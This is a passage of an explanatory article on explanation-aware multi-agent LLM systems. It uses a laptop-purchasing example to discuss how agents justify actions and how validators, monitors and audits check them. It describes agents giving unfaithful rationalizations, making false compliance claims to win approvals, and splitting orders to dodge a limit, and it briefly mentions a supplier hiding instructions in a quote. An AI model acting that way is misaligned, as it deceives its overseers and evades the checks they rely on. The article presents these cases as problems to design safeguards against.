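# Explanation-aware multi-agent systems: requiring agents to justify their decisions, and what it costs to check the justifications

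## What it means for an agent to justify a decision

An explanation-aware multi-agent system is a group of interacting programs in which a program that proposes an action must also give reasons for it. Another program or a person may check those reasons before the action goes through. In recent work the programs mostly run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. LLMs write reasons fluently whether or not the reasons are any good, so getting a justification is easier than deciding what it has to contain and how far to trust it.

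Suppose a company uses two agents to buy equipment. The purchasing agent proposes ordering 40 laptops from a named supplier at $1,150 each, $46,000 in all. The budget agent approves or rejects the order. It enforces a limit of $50,000, a list of approved suppliers, and a rule that every order must come with two quotes.

The budget agent can check from the order alone that 40 laptops at $1,150 each come to $46,000, which is under the limit, and whether the supplier is on the list. It cannot tell whether the supplier quoted $1,150, whether that price includes delivery and warranty, whether anyone obtained a second quote, or whether the company needs 40 laptops. If delivery and warranty add more than $100 per machine, the order goes over the limit. An agent that guessed the price could send the same order as one that had done its work properly.

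Suppose the purchasing agent also sends its reasons. The total is $46,000, against a limit of $50,000, and the supplier is on the list. The order comes with two quotes, one at $1,150 with delivery included and one at $1,210, and the agent chose the cheaper one. Forty new employees start next month. The budget agent can check these statements against sources outside the message, such as the quote files, the supplier list and perhaps the personnel records. If the purchasing agent adds that the laptops are excellent value, the budget agent has nothing to check that claim against, so the claim adds little to the justification.

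### The terms

An agent here is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives a fuller list of properties: an agent runs without direct human intervention and has some control over its own state, exchanges messages with other agents and possibly with people, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative instead of only reacting. A multi-agent system is several agents whose actions affect one another or a shared task.

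The purchasing agent is the proposer, which puts forward an action with a justification. The budget agent is the validator, which accepts or rejects it. A validator does not have to be an LLM or even an agent. It can be a few lines of code that check a total, or a finance manager who reads a quote.

An explanation is an account of why an agent acted as it did, whereas a justification is an account of why the action is permitted or right, given rules and evidence that both sides share. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, but an agent can give one without the other. If the purchasing agent reports that it chose the supplier because the name came first in the catalogue, it has explained the choice but not justified it. If it reports an approved supplier, two quotes and a total under the limit, it has justified the order, though those facts may have had nothing to do with how it made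 the decision.

### True, valid, faithful

The budget agent can ask whether the statements in a justification are true, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether they are the reasons the purchasing agent acted on. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two.

Checking whether a justification is true means comparing each of its statements with the world or with a record of it. If the purchasing agent writes that two quotes are attached to the order, but one of the files is a brochure, the statement is false even if the rest of the argument is coherent.

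A justification is valid if its conclusion follows from its statements. Suppose the purchasing agent gives a shorter justification, that the order complies because the total is under $50,000 and the supplier is on the list. Both statements may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the company also requires two quotes and the agent has left them out. A validator that checks the message sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong, so it has to start from the rules and look for what is missing. A justification is correct if its statements are true and its conclusion follows from them.

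Faithfulness is harder. A faithful explanation states the considerations that actually produced the decision. Suppose the purchasing agent always orders from the supplier it used last, and this month that supplier happens to be the cheaper of the two. It obtains a second quote afterwards because the rule requires one, and writes that it chose the cheaper offer. Every statement about the order is true and the order complies with the rule, but the explanation is unfaithful because price played no part in the choice.

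That arguably doesn't matter for this order, since it is compliant and the budget agent's job is to let compliant orders through. It matters once somebody uses the stated reason to predict what the agent will do next. A manager who believes that the agent picks the cheaper quote may stop checking, and next month the habitual supplier may cost $5,000 more. A validator that checks every order against every rule therefore has little need for faithful reasons, but one that checks a few orders and extrapolates to the rest does need them. This is a concern with LLM agents because *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports systematic mismatches between what such agents say, believe and do in strategic games.

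### Two bills, and a message that may be worth nothing

A justification costs something to produce. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, write the cost as a sum,

C = C_tok + C_lat + C_opp,

where the first term covers tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, and by which providers usually charge), the second covers delay, and the third covers whatever else the agent could have done with the same computation. For the laptops, the tokens are probably the small item. Waiting a day for the second supplier to answer may cost more than all the text that the two agents exchange.

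To check the justification, the budget agent opens two files, finds the price in each, compares the model numbers, and looks up the supplier. Its work grows with the share of orders it checks and the number of statements it checks in each. The proposer can also shift work between itself and the checker. An LLM can quickly write three paragraphs of prose with no file references, but they are slow for anyone to verify. A price with a pointer to the page of the quote takes a little more care to produce and almost no effort to check.

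Whether the budget agent can avoid the second bill by believing the justification without checking it depends on what the purchasing agent stands to gain. Suppose that 80 percent of orders comply with the rules, and that the purchasing agent earns credit for every approval, whether or not the order complies. If nobody checks, the purchasing agent does best by writing "two quotes accompany this order" every time. The budget agent then sees the same sentence on good and bad orders, and after reading it should still put the chance of compliance at 80 percent. The sentence therefore carries no information, although writing and reading it used tokens.

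Now suppose that occasional checks, with a penalty for false claims, reduce the sentence to one in ten of the non-compliant orders, while all the compliant ones still carry it. Out of 100 orders the budget agent sees it on 80 good ones and 2 bad ones, and the chance of compliance given the sentence rises to 80/82, or about 98 percent. The wording is the same as before. (The figures are invented; the arithmetic would run the same way with others.)

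Bańka and Chudziak warn that the reasoning LLM agents attach to their actions can degenerate into cheap talk, the economists' term for costless messages that nobody verifies. Whether it does depends on the agents' interests. If the purchasing agent had wanted only compliant orders to go through, it would have had no motive to write the sentence on a noncompliant one, and the budget agent could have learned something from unchecked text. Wooldridge and Jennings describe two assumptions that would rule out such a motive to mislead: veracity, that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information, and benevolence, that agents have no conflicting goals. They present these as assumptions that some researchers make, so a designer has to ask whether they hold in a given system. Even veracity rules out only statements an agent knows to be false, so an LLM that misreads a quote can still send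 a false price with no motive to deceive.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers wanted programs to explain their decisions long before there were LLM agents. One well-developed line of work concerns BDI agents, named for beliefs, desires and intentions. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) argued that a program in a fast-changing environment needs information about the likely state of the world (beliefs), its objectives and their priorities (desires), and the course of action it has currently chosen (intentions). These need not resemble human mental states, and a belief may simply be a variable or a database entry. The program needs intentions because reconsidering every choice at every step takes too long, while never reconsidering is dangerous. Rao and Georgeff's example was an air-traffic system then being tested at Sydney airport, where the wind can change while the program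 is still working out the order of landings.

A program that stores its grounds for acting in this explicit form can also report them. In *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, Winikoff (2017) showed how to do this from a record of the run. The system answers "why did you do this?" with the closest earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented the action, and the programmer can keep asking "why?" back to the initial goal. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) uses the example of an agent that fetches its own staff card in order to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why?" has six items, including that the agent has a card of its own, that a colleague whose office has better coffee is out, and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer has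 only two items, that it has its own card and that it prefers to use it. These answers come from the structures that drove the choice, so they are faithful with almost no extra work. The exception is the preference, which the basic method infers from the fact that the agent took one available option over another, and which is therefore a rather weak reason.

An agent can report its reasons faithfully even when the beliefs behind them are false. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) verify BDI-style agents by exhaustively exploring their possible choices. They deliberately replace the property that nothing bad ever happens with a weaker one, that the agent never believes that something bad happens. Their guarantees therefore cover the agent's decisions, while the effects in the world need separate analysis. A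 BDI purchasing agent could pass such a test, report its reasons faithfully, and still order against an expired quote that it believes is valid.

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "explainable agency" for an agent's general ability to explain its decisions. The agent should explain the choices in its plan, including the alternatives it rejected, report what it did, and account for departures from the plan, all in terms familiar to people. *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) adds norms. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley's example is a driver who runs red lights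 to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital and afterwards argues that saving a life came before traffic law. Langley conjectured that an agent with the first two abilities needs no extra mechanisms for the third, but he called this a hypothesis to test experimentally, since norms may require richer explanations than ordinary goals do.

Langley also refused to count plausible after-the-fact rationalization as explanation, and he concluded that opaque policies learned from large training sets were inadequate. An LLM purchasing agent fails that standard, however sensible its paragraph about quotes. The 2026 work on LLM agents starts from the case he excluded. Bańka and Chudziak use the term "explanation-aware" for systems whose agents send each other reasons and check some of them. They rely on checks and penalties for reliability and do not claim that the agents are inherently truthful.

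### People and programs as readers

Most of the older work studied explanations meant for people, and found that they do not reliably help. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues studied teams of people and agents that had to deliver colored blocks in a set order. The agents' explanations improved people's experience but did not always improve the team's performance. The human study in Winikoff's coffee paper found no clear benefit from explaining at all, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none. Part of the difficulty is that explanations take up people's attention. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues have robots offer an explanation only when its estimated value outweighs the workload and habituation it would cause.

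Those studies asked whether people trusted, understood or worked better with an agent, so they tell a designer little about whether the budget agent should demand reasons. A validating program can check the fortieth order of the day as reliably as the first, but it needs statements in a form that it can match against a record, and access to the record. Luebbers and colleagues also define a justification partly by its intent to convince or influence a human teammate. That is reasonable when drones and a person are searching for the same treasure, but being easy to convince is a weakness in a validator that has to refuse bad orders.

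The laptop order may well need both kinds of account. The budget agent needs the total, the supplier's identifier and the two quotes. A finance manager who asks next month why everybody got this model instead of the cheaper one needs a two-sentence explanation, which would be hard to extract from a list of fields.

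## Choosing what must be explained, and to whom

Before choosing a format for an explanation or a way to check it, a designer has to decide what it must explain and who will read it. For example, if a finance manager asks why every order since March has gone to the same supplier, an explanation of a single order cannot answer the question.

In the purchasing system, an explanation could cover one action, such as ordering from this supplier, or the plan behind it, such as collecting two quotes before ordering. It could also cover the agent's learned policy, which is how it chooses suppliers across all cases. If an order carries a wrong price, the explanation may need to identify which agent introduced it. If orders keep arriving just under the limit, it has to account for the behaviour of the whole group. The reader may be a developer who repairs the system, a user who relies on its output,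 someone the decision affects (such as the supplier that lost the order), an auditor who arrives a year later, or another agent.

Surveys have classified these possibilities. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) starts with why a system should explain itself, and treats explanation as not helpful, beneficial or critical. It also separates explanations that people receive before a task from those they receive during or after it. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, separates generating an explanation from communicating it, and recommends that an agent keep a model of what its user knows and update it as the user learns. *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019) proposed choosing a suitable explanation for each scenario and each agent. EXTRAAMAS, a workshop series on explainable and transparent agents, has run since 2019. The experiments are less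 complete than the classifications, covering only some combinations of what is explained and to whom.

### One action among several agents

When agents interact, the cause of one agent's action often lies in what another was doing. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system that looks for such causes by rerunning a scene with something changed. Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. AXIS gives an LLM a text description of what the vehicles did. The LLM then sends a driving simulator one of four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, make one behave differently from a given moment, or look up what one was doing. The simulator runs the command and returns the result as text. The LLM drafts an explanation and sends another command, for up to ten rounds, then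 writes a final explanation from all the information gathered. In the lane-change scene, vehicle 0 no longer needed to change lanes when vehicle 1 was removed, so vehicle 1 was the cause. A separate planning program makes the driving decisions, so the LLM is explaining that program's behaviour rather than its own.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested this with five LLMs on ten scenarios of up to five vehicles. A sixth LLM graded the explanations, and no people took part. The grader scored correctness against an expert's account of each scene, and the scores rose for all five models, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with standard errors of about 0.3 on each score. The grader also had to use the explanation to predict a vehicle's goal and its next action. Goal prediction improved for four models, but action prediction got worse for three. With explanations from DeepSeek-V3,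 one of those three, the grader predicted the next action correctly 45 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when it had no explanation. The comparison also favours AXIS somewhat, because Gyevnár and colleagues scored it on the round with the best combined preference and correctness, while the same LLM without the simulator had one attempt.

The method is attractive wherever a simulator exists. To test whether the purchasing agent really chooses by price, a company could swap the prices on the two quotes and run the agent again. AXIS explanations also tend to mention what would have happened otherwise, which suits human readers. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), drawing on a survey by Tim Miller, describes explaining as a social process, in which the explainer gives the listener the needed information, followed by a cognitive one, in which the listener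 compares possible causes.

Explaining a whole learned policy is harder, and there are fewer results to report. Gyevnár and colleagues describe an earlier system, SysLLM, which uses an LLM to summarize a policy from recordings of its behaviour. The summaries agreed with experts' insights, but only for a single agent in simple grid worlds.

### A failed run, for the developer

A developer usually wants to know where a run went wrong, but the best-known explanation methods in machine learning, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to one prediction. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares feature attribution with diagnosis from the log of an agent's run. On a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable when the researchers altered the inputs (a rank correlation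 of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a neural network). The researchers then had GPT-5 read the logs of 50 runs of an agent that handles airline customers' requests. Without knowing the outcome of each run, GPT-5 flagged violations under six headings, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task.

Losing track was the best predictor of failure. GPT-5 flagged it in 53 percent of the failed runs and 19 percent of the successful ones. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5 percent of the time and runs without it 73.5 percent, a drop of 36 percentage points. The abstract's figure of 49 percent is the relative drop. The percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, although the experiment overview lists 28 and 22. On either count, only about ten failed runs had the flag. On a second set of 33 web tasks the agent succeeded only twice, so the comparison there is weak evidence.

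Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in such runs. Their experiment tests this only weakly, because they applied SHAP to a small model that predicted success from GPT-5's six flags. SHAP had no access to the steps of a run, so it could not have identified a faulty one. The conclusion is probably still right, because a list of which features matter on average would not show a developer that the agent booked the wrong date at step 14.

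They also propose a format, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which designers can use even if they disagree with the comparison. It contains an explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and signals of its reliability, such as whether replaying the run gives the same result. For the laptop order, the explanation could be that the agent chose the cheaper of two quotes. The evidence would be the two files and the log of the search that found them. The reliability signal would be a program's check of whether the price in the order matches the price in the file.

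With several agents, the developer also has to find out which agent's step failed. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 practitioners about this. One reported waiting ten minutes for a workflow to finish in order to check a fix, and another said that nobody yet knew how to divide credit for a result among three agents. XAGEN, the tool they then built, turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, lets people comment on outputs, and has an LLM score each task against its goal. Eight people used XAGEN and a baseline (raw logs plus a commercial dashboard) to debug two deliberately misconfigured workflows, one for web design and one for academic writing. They rated XAGEN higher on all four subjective measures and liked the flowchart best. The study did not measure how quickly they found the faults or whether they corrected them. Some participants pasted the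 LLM's reasons for its scores straight into the agents' instructions, which is convenient but relies on those reasons being correct.

*BLADE* (2026) looks for the agent responsible for an error by examining the handoffs between agents. If the budget agent approves a price of $1,150 when the quote is $1,510, the purchasing agent may have misread the quote, or it may have copied the figure from another agent that misread it. The wrong number is the same in both cases, so finding the source of the error requires comparing what each agent received with what it passed on. The work of comparing every pair of events grows quickly, since a run with 50 events has 1,225 pairs. BLADE selects the handoffs that seem to carry information and checks that the receiving agent preserved the meaning of its source and did not present a guess as fact.

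### Who contributed, for the user

People who only use the system may also want to know which agent did what. Rapp, Feick and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested four ways of showing this in *Who Did What?* (2026). Two versions had a text box above the answer that named the agents, and one of these also listed what each agent had done. The other two used avatars, drawn figures with a symbol of each agent's skill, such as a magnifying glass for search. One placed each avatar next to that agent's output, and the other merged the avatars into one figure next to the combined answer. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed results from 121, each of whom did four office-style tasks with one version.

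Questionnaires on satisfaction with the explanation, change in trust, and mental load showed no significant differences between the versions (all p > 0.10), and a Bayesian analysis leaned towards no difference. In interviews with 20 of the participants, people said separate avatars beside the outputs helped them work out which agent had done what. But every version showed which agents had contributed, so the experiment didn't test whether showing this is better than hiding it. The questionnaires also measured people's opinions of the system, which are a poor guide to whether they would have noticed a wrong answer. For now, a designer can probably pick the cheapest of the four displays.

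### Shared and opposed interests

Sometimes the thing to explain is a relationship. In a mixed-motive game, where players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict, a move can make sense only because of whom it helps. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, worked mainly with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for Europe. To explain Austria's move a, they estimate what it is worth to every player j:

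U_j(a) = E[R_j + γV_j(s′)],

where R_j is the player's immediate reward, V_j(s′) is an estimate of its prospects in the position s′ that follows, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The average runs over the moves that the other players are likely to make. A second calculation lets everybody move freely in many simulated turns and correlates the results of each pair of players. A correlation near +1 means that two players tend to gain together, and one near −1 that each gains at the other's expense. A third explanation simply shows the others' most probable moves.

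The researchers tested these explanations on 23 Diplomacy players, who rated a stronger and a weaker strategy before and after reading an explanation. When the explanation combined all three kinds, 65 percent of players became more willing to play the stronger strategy and none became less willing. Orner and colleagues also tested explanations in a simpler game, where LLM agents exchange messages and then accuse or clear one another of a robbery. After reading the explanations, 33 computer science students moved towards the better of two messages in 73 percent of cases. LLM agents that received the explanations also followed them most of the time.

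The better option always had the higher expected value, and the explanations displayed expected values. The studies therefore cannot show whether people understood the position or just did as the explanation suggested. This uncertainty is tolerable in an adviser to Diplomacy players, but less so in a validator.

The correlations could be more useful to the system's designers. If a company simulates a few hundred orders and finds that the purchasing agent gains mainly when the budget agent loses, it has reason not to trust unchecked claims between the two.

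Another agent may need much less explanation than a person does. *Let's Talk This Out* (2026) uses contracts in which a component guarantees its behaviour only while certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. A violated assumption becomes the starting point for negotiating new ones while the system runs. If the purchasing agent promised laptops by the first of the month on the assumption that the supplier had them in stock, the budget agent needs to be told that the stock has run out, but not how the purchasing agent found the supplier.

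### Auditors and affected people

An auditor often asks about things that nobody thought to explain at the time. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed 10 governance practitioners and surveyed 370 executives. Of the executives, 76.1 percent rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources critical or highly critical, and 80.2 percent said the same of automatic blocks on policy violations. The interviewees also wanted a register of the company's agents, a map of their connections, and a record of the permissions each agent held when it acted. One interviewee, in healthcare, explained why permissions matter. If an employee with access to patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, the colleague can reach the records through the agent. The agent's reasons for any single action, even if honest, would not reveal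 this. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their survey measures demand for records but does not test whether the records help anyone find a fault.

*AUDITA* (2026) is about an auditor who has reason to distrust the company. It proposes signed and sealed records that let the auditor work out afterwards which agent caused an accident. The attribution is exact if the company can replay the run exactly, but only statistical on hosted models whose output varies between runs. A company that rents its LLM from a provider may therefore have to accept weaker evidence.

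The EU's AI Act also sets duties toward both kinds of reader, for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 13 requires them to come with instructions and to be transparent enough for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86 covers people affected by decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

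The Digital Omnibus amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from Articles 12 and 13, so the postponement may not extend to it, and a deployer should check. Ordering laptops is not a listed use. If the company used the same two agents to rank job applicants, which is a listed use, it would owe a rejected applicant an explanation that a log of tool calls does not provide.

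### Writing the choice down

*Position: Multi-Agent Explainability Needs Contracts Before Methods*, a paper at ICML 2026, one of the main machine learning conferences, argues that researchers seldom specify any of this. It reports that among 2,381 papers related to multi-agent systems from leading machine learning venues between 2021 and 2025, 65 percent name no stakeholder, 76 percent give no quantitative bounds for evaluation, and 99 percent ignore auditability. It proposes that researchers write two specifications before they develop a method. One of these, the research contract, has six elements. If their names are read naturally, a designer could fill them in for the purchasing system as follows. The figures are invented.

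| Element | What the designer decides | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | What needs explaining | Why this order complies with the purchasing rules |
| Stakeholder | Who will use the explanation | The budget agent; the finance manager gets a separate contract |
| Intervention unit | What to change in order to test it | One quote: swap its price or remove the file, then run the agent again |
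| Evaluation bounds | How good is good enough | At most 1 in 100 non-compliant orders gets through, at most 2 in 100 compliant ones bounce, and a check takes under ten seconds |
| Adversarial context | Who might gain by misleading the reader | The purchasing agent earns credit for approvals; a supplier could hide instructions to the agent in a quote |
| Auditability | What a later reader can reconstruct | The order, both quote files, the rules in force that day and the verdict |

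The agent contract describes how the agents should behave, which provides a standard for identifying and explaining deviations. Under it, the purchasing agent is obliged to attach two quotes, permitted to order from approved suppliers up to $50,000, and prohibited from splitting an order to stay under that limit. The contract also sets violation criteria, which define what counts as a breach, such as two orders for the same model within a week that together exceed $50,000. Its accountability chain runs from the agent to the team that operates it and then to the manager who approved its use.

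Filling in both contracts for the same system reveals a mistake in the first. Suppose the company needs 60 laptops, which would cost $69,000, and the purchasing agent sends two orders of 30 at $34,500 each. Each order comes with two genuine quotes and follows every rule for a single order, so the agent can justify each one flawlessly even though the combined purchase is prohibited. To catch this, the designer has to expand what the agent must explain from one order to all recent orders for the same item.

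I would be more careful with the count than with the contracts. It does suggest that these papers offer very little guidance on audits, since 1 percent of 2,381 is about two dozen papers. But the sample consists of papers related to multi-agent systems, many of which don't set out to explain anything. A paper on training robots to share a warehouse has no particular reason to name the reader of an explanation. The percentages would be more informative about explainability research if they covered only papers that offer explanations. The sample also leaves out venues where readers get more attention, such as the design conference that published the Karlsruhe experiment. Even if the gaps are large, counting them can't show that researchers who fill in the contracts produce better explanations.

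The complaint fits some of the work above. AXIS used an LLM in place of human readers, and neither AXIS nor XAGEN set a minimum score for relying on an explanation. A second position paper, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, makes a similar complaint about explainability in general. It draws on conference papers and a survey of practitioners to report that explanations rarely influence real-world work.

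### Which decisions deserve a justification

A designer who has filled in the contract still has to decide which actions need a justification. The first consideration is whether the action alone shows compliance. An order doesn't show whether the agent followed the two-quote rule, but it does show whether the agent stayed within the spending limit. Even when the stakes are high, as with a $5 million order under a $6 million limit, the spending limit requires no justification because a checker can confirm compliance by multiplying price by quantity.

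Where the action does not reveal compliance, the answer depends on what a mistake costs after the company has undone whatever it can. Let p be the chance that a decision breaks a rule, d the share of violations that the justification and its check would catch, L the loss that remains after any reversal, and C the cost of writing and checking the justification, including the cost of good orders wrongly turned away. A justification pays for itself if

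p × d × L > C.

Suppose 5 percent of orders break the two-quote rule and checking catches 80 percent of those. If the company can return the laptops for a fee of $300, demanding a justification saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $300 = $12 per order on average. That justifies spending $2 on computation, but not a delay that costs $40. If the supplier takes no returns and the wrong laptops resell at half price, the loss L is $23,000 and the saving rises to $920.

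p is often a guess, and L is hard to estimate when the harm is a leaked patient record. The comparison still helps decide when to require a justification. If the company cannot undo an action, the agent must justify it before acting. If the action is low-stakes and reversible, it may be enough to log the reason and read it only if something goes wrong. The company must also decide whether to check every justification or only some of them. Where Article 86 applies, the deployer owes the rejected applicant an explanation regardless of how the comparison turns out.

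## Justifications that a program can check

The simplest justification that a program can check is a list of typed claims. Each claim is a statement in a fixed field (a number, a category, or yes or no) that the program can compare with a record or a rule. The most demanding is a formal proof. A stronger form takes the proposer more work but lets the checker conclude more when the justification passes. Even a flawless proof relies on records and rules, so bad orders will still pass the check if those are wrong or incomplete.

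### The laptop order as typed claims

Suppose the budget agent stops accepting prose justifications and gives the purchasing agent a form to fill in. Each line contains one claim and, where needed, a pointer to the record that supports it.

| Claim | Value | What the budget agent's program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 × $1,150 = $46,000 | Multiplies, then compares with the $50,000 limit | Pass |
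| Supplier | No. 207 | Looks up the number in the approved list | Pass |
| First quote | $1,150, delivery included, file Q1 | Reads the price and delivery fields in the file | Pass |
| Second quote | $1,210, file Q2 | Reads the price field and confirms that a different supplier issued the quote | Pass |
| Cheaper quote chosen | Yes | Compares $1,150 with $1,210 | Pass |
| New employees next month | 40 | Counts start dates in the personnel records | Pass |

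The check takes one multiplication and a few lookups, and it gives the same result every time. It would catch a price that the purchasing agent copied wrongly from the file, or a second quote that was actually a brochure. A pass shows that the claims match the records and satisfy the written rules.

The order can still be bad. Suppose the supplier actually quoted $1,510, and the purchasing agent mistyped the figure when it filed the quote. The order and the file then contain the same error, so they agree. The company can reduce this risk by taking the price from a source that the purchasing agent cannot edit, such as the supplier's website.

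Or suppose that the two suppliers have the same owner, who sent the higher quote to make the lower one look good. The company wanted competing quotes, but its rule only requires two quotes from different suppliers. The program has no rule about ownership to apply.

The form also has a field for delivery but none for the warranty. A warranty charge could push the order over the limit without the purchasing agent making a false claim, because the form doesn't ask for that charge. The company can add a field once somebody notices, but it can't foresee every cost that a supplier might leave out of a price. The reasoning artifacts in Bańka and Chudziak's trading experiment, discussed later under audits, pair typed claims with a short text. Agents can use the text to include information that has no field, but a program that only compares fields will ignore it.

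Some rules concern a sequence of messages, and no single form can show whether the agents followed them. A runtime monitor is a program that watches messages and compares their sequence with a protocol. RV4JaCa, a tool that Engelmann, Ferrando and colleagues described in 2022, intercepts messages between agents built on the JaCaMo platform and passes them to a monitor that holds a formal description of the allowed conversations. For the purchasing system, the protocol might require two quotes to arrive before any order goes out. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier orders could also catch the company's split purchase of 60 laptops. But the monitor checks only that a message of the right kind arrived at the right time, so a quote with a false price would pass.

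### Statements with named authors

A typed claim doesn't show who vouches for it. This matters most when the agents belong to different organisations, each with its own rules. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) addresses this case for medical data, where the rules themselves can be confidential. For example, a rule that nobody may process a certain cancer file without Pam's consent reveals something about Pam, so the organisations cannot simply publish all their rules in one shared database.

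JustAct works in four steps:

1. The agents settle on a few agreements, which contain the general rules. Every agent sees the same agreements, and they change rarely.
2. Any agent can make a statement, which is a message containing facts or rules. The system marks each statement with its author, so nobody can make one in another agent's name. The author can send it only to those who need it.
3. An agent that wants to act picks one agreement and collects the statements it needs. This bundle is its justification.
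4. Anyone who sees the action can check the bundle.

The action counts as permitted if the bundle passes three tests. It must rest on an agreement that is in force at the time. Every statement in it must have come from its named author. Together, the facts and rules in the bundle must not lead to the conclusion "error". The agents write prohibitions as rules for reaching that conclusion, for example "error if anyone reads the file without the hospital's authorization".

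Esterhuyse and colleagues work through a case involving two real Dutch institutions, the St. Antonius hospital and the research institute SURF. Amy, an invented data scientist, wants to know how many patients the hospital has. Under the agreement, anyone who reads data, or anything computed from it, needs authorization from whoever controls the data. SURF states that it has supplied a function that counts entries. Amy states a task, applying this function to the patient file. The hospital states that the file exists and that it controls the file. Because the file is sensitive, the hospital decides to run the task itself and states that it authorizes this. Its bundle, which consists of the agreement and these four statements, doesn't lead to "error", so the hospital may act.

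Amy still can't read the result. The number comes from the patient file, so she also needs the hospital's authorization to read it, and any bundle she assembled without that authorization would lead to "error". She waits until the hospital decides that a bare count is harmless and states the authorization. Then she reads the number.

A user called Dan also states that he controls the patient file. This breaks no rule, but it has no effect because nobody needs the statement and everybody leaves it out of their justifications. The hospital's claim to control the file takes effect because the same message establishes that the file exists, so anyone who wants to use the file has to include that message.

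Dan should fail, but the way he fails shows a weakness. The check covers only what the actor chooses to put in the bundle. Suppose the laptop company's compliance office states that supplier 207 is suspended, and the agreement contains the rule "error if the supplier is suspended". The purchasing agent can leave that statement out of its bundle and pass the check. A designer should instead write the rule as "error unless the compliance office has cleared the supplier", so that the purchasing agent has to include the clearance. Even then, nobody can withdraw a statement in JustAct, so a clearance from March would still count in October unless the agents changed the agreement.

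If an action passes the check, the named parties have stated everything the agreement requires. The action will also pass when later auditors check it, because new statements can never make a permitted action prohibited. Esterhuyse and colleagues prove this with a program that checks mathematical proofs. Passing doesn't show that the statements are true, since the hospital could state that a file exists when it doesn't.

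Esterhuyse and colleagues call their prototype's running time acceptable but publish no measurements. They expect the actor to do most of the computation, because it may have to search a great many combinations of statements to find a bundle that passes. An auditor evaluates only one bundle, and the prototype stops after 30,000 inference steps and treats anything unfinished as invalid. The prototype logs prohibited actions for a later audit instead of blocking them, so it suits only reversible actions.

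### Promises and objections

Some of the best evidence for a claim is a promise. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, build a logic in which commitments serve as justifications. In this logic C(x, y, Q, P) means that x has promised y to bring about P if Q holds. A formula for the laptop order could be

C(supplier, purchaser, order, unit price $1,150) :_budget total $46,000.

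The supplier has promised the purchasing agent a price of $1,150 per laptop if it orders. The formula means that the budget agent accepts this promise as a justification for the claim that the total is $46,000. The subscript shows which agent accepts the evidence, since another agent might not.

If s justifies "F implies G" and t justifies F, then s and t together justify G. The logic has a separate operator for explanations. For example, a supplier's delay may explain why a seller missed a deadline, but it doesn't release the seller from its obligation. If either s or t only explains its part, then together they only explain G. A program can apply these rules step by step, and so prevent an agent from presenting an excuse as a permission.

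Letia and Groza also list critical questions that another agent can raise against a justification, such as whether a stronger commitment supports the opposite decision. In their example, a grandfather promises to pay for his grandson's trip, which justifies the father in buying the boy a new bag. If the grandfather then promises to pay for the trip and a bag, the father has a justification for not buying one.

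Argumentation theory treats such objections in general. In a 1995 paper on the acceptability of arguments, Phan Minh Dung represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Take three arguments about the laptops:

- A: The order complies, because it uses the cheaper of two quotes.
- B: The $1,150 quote has expired. (This attacks A.)
- C: The supplier extended the quote to the end of the month. (This attacks B.)

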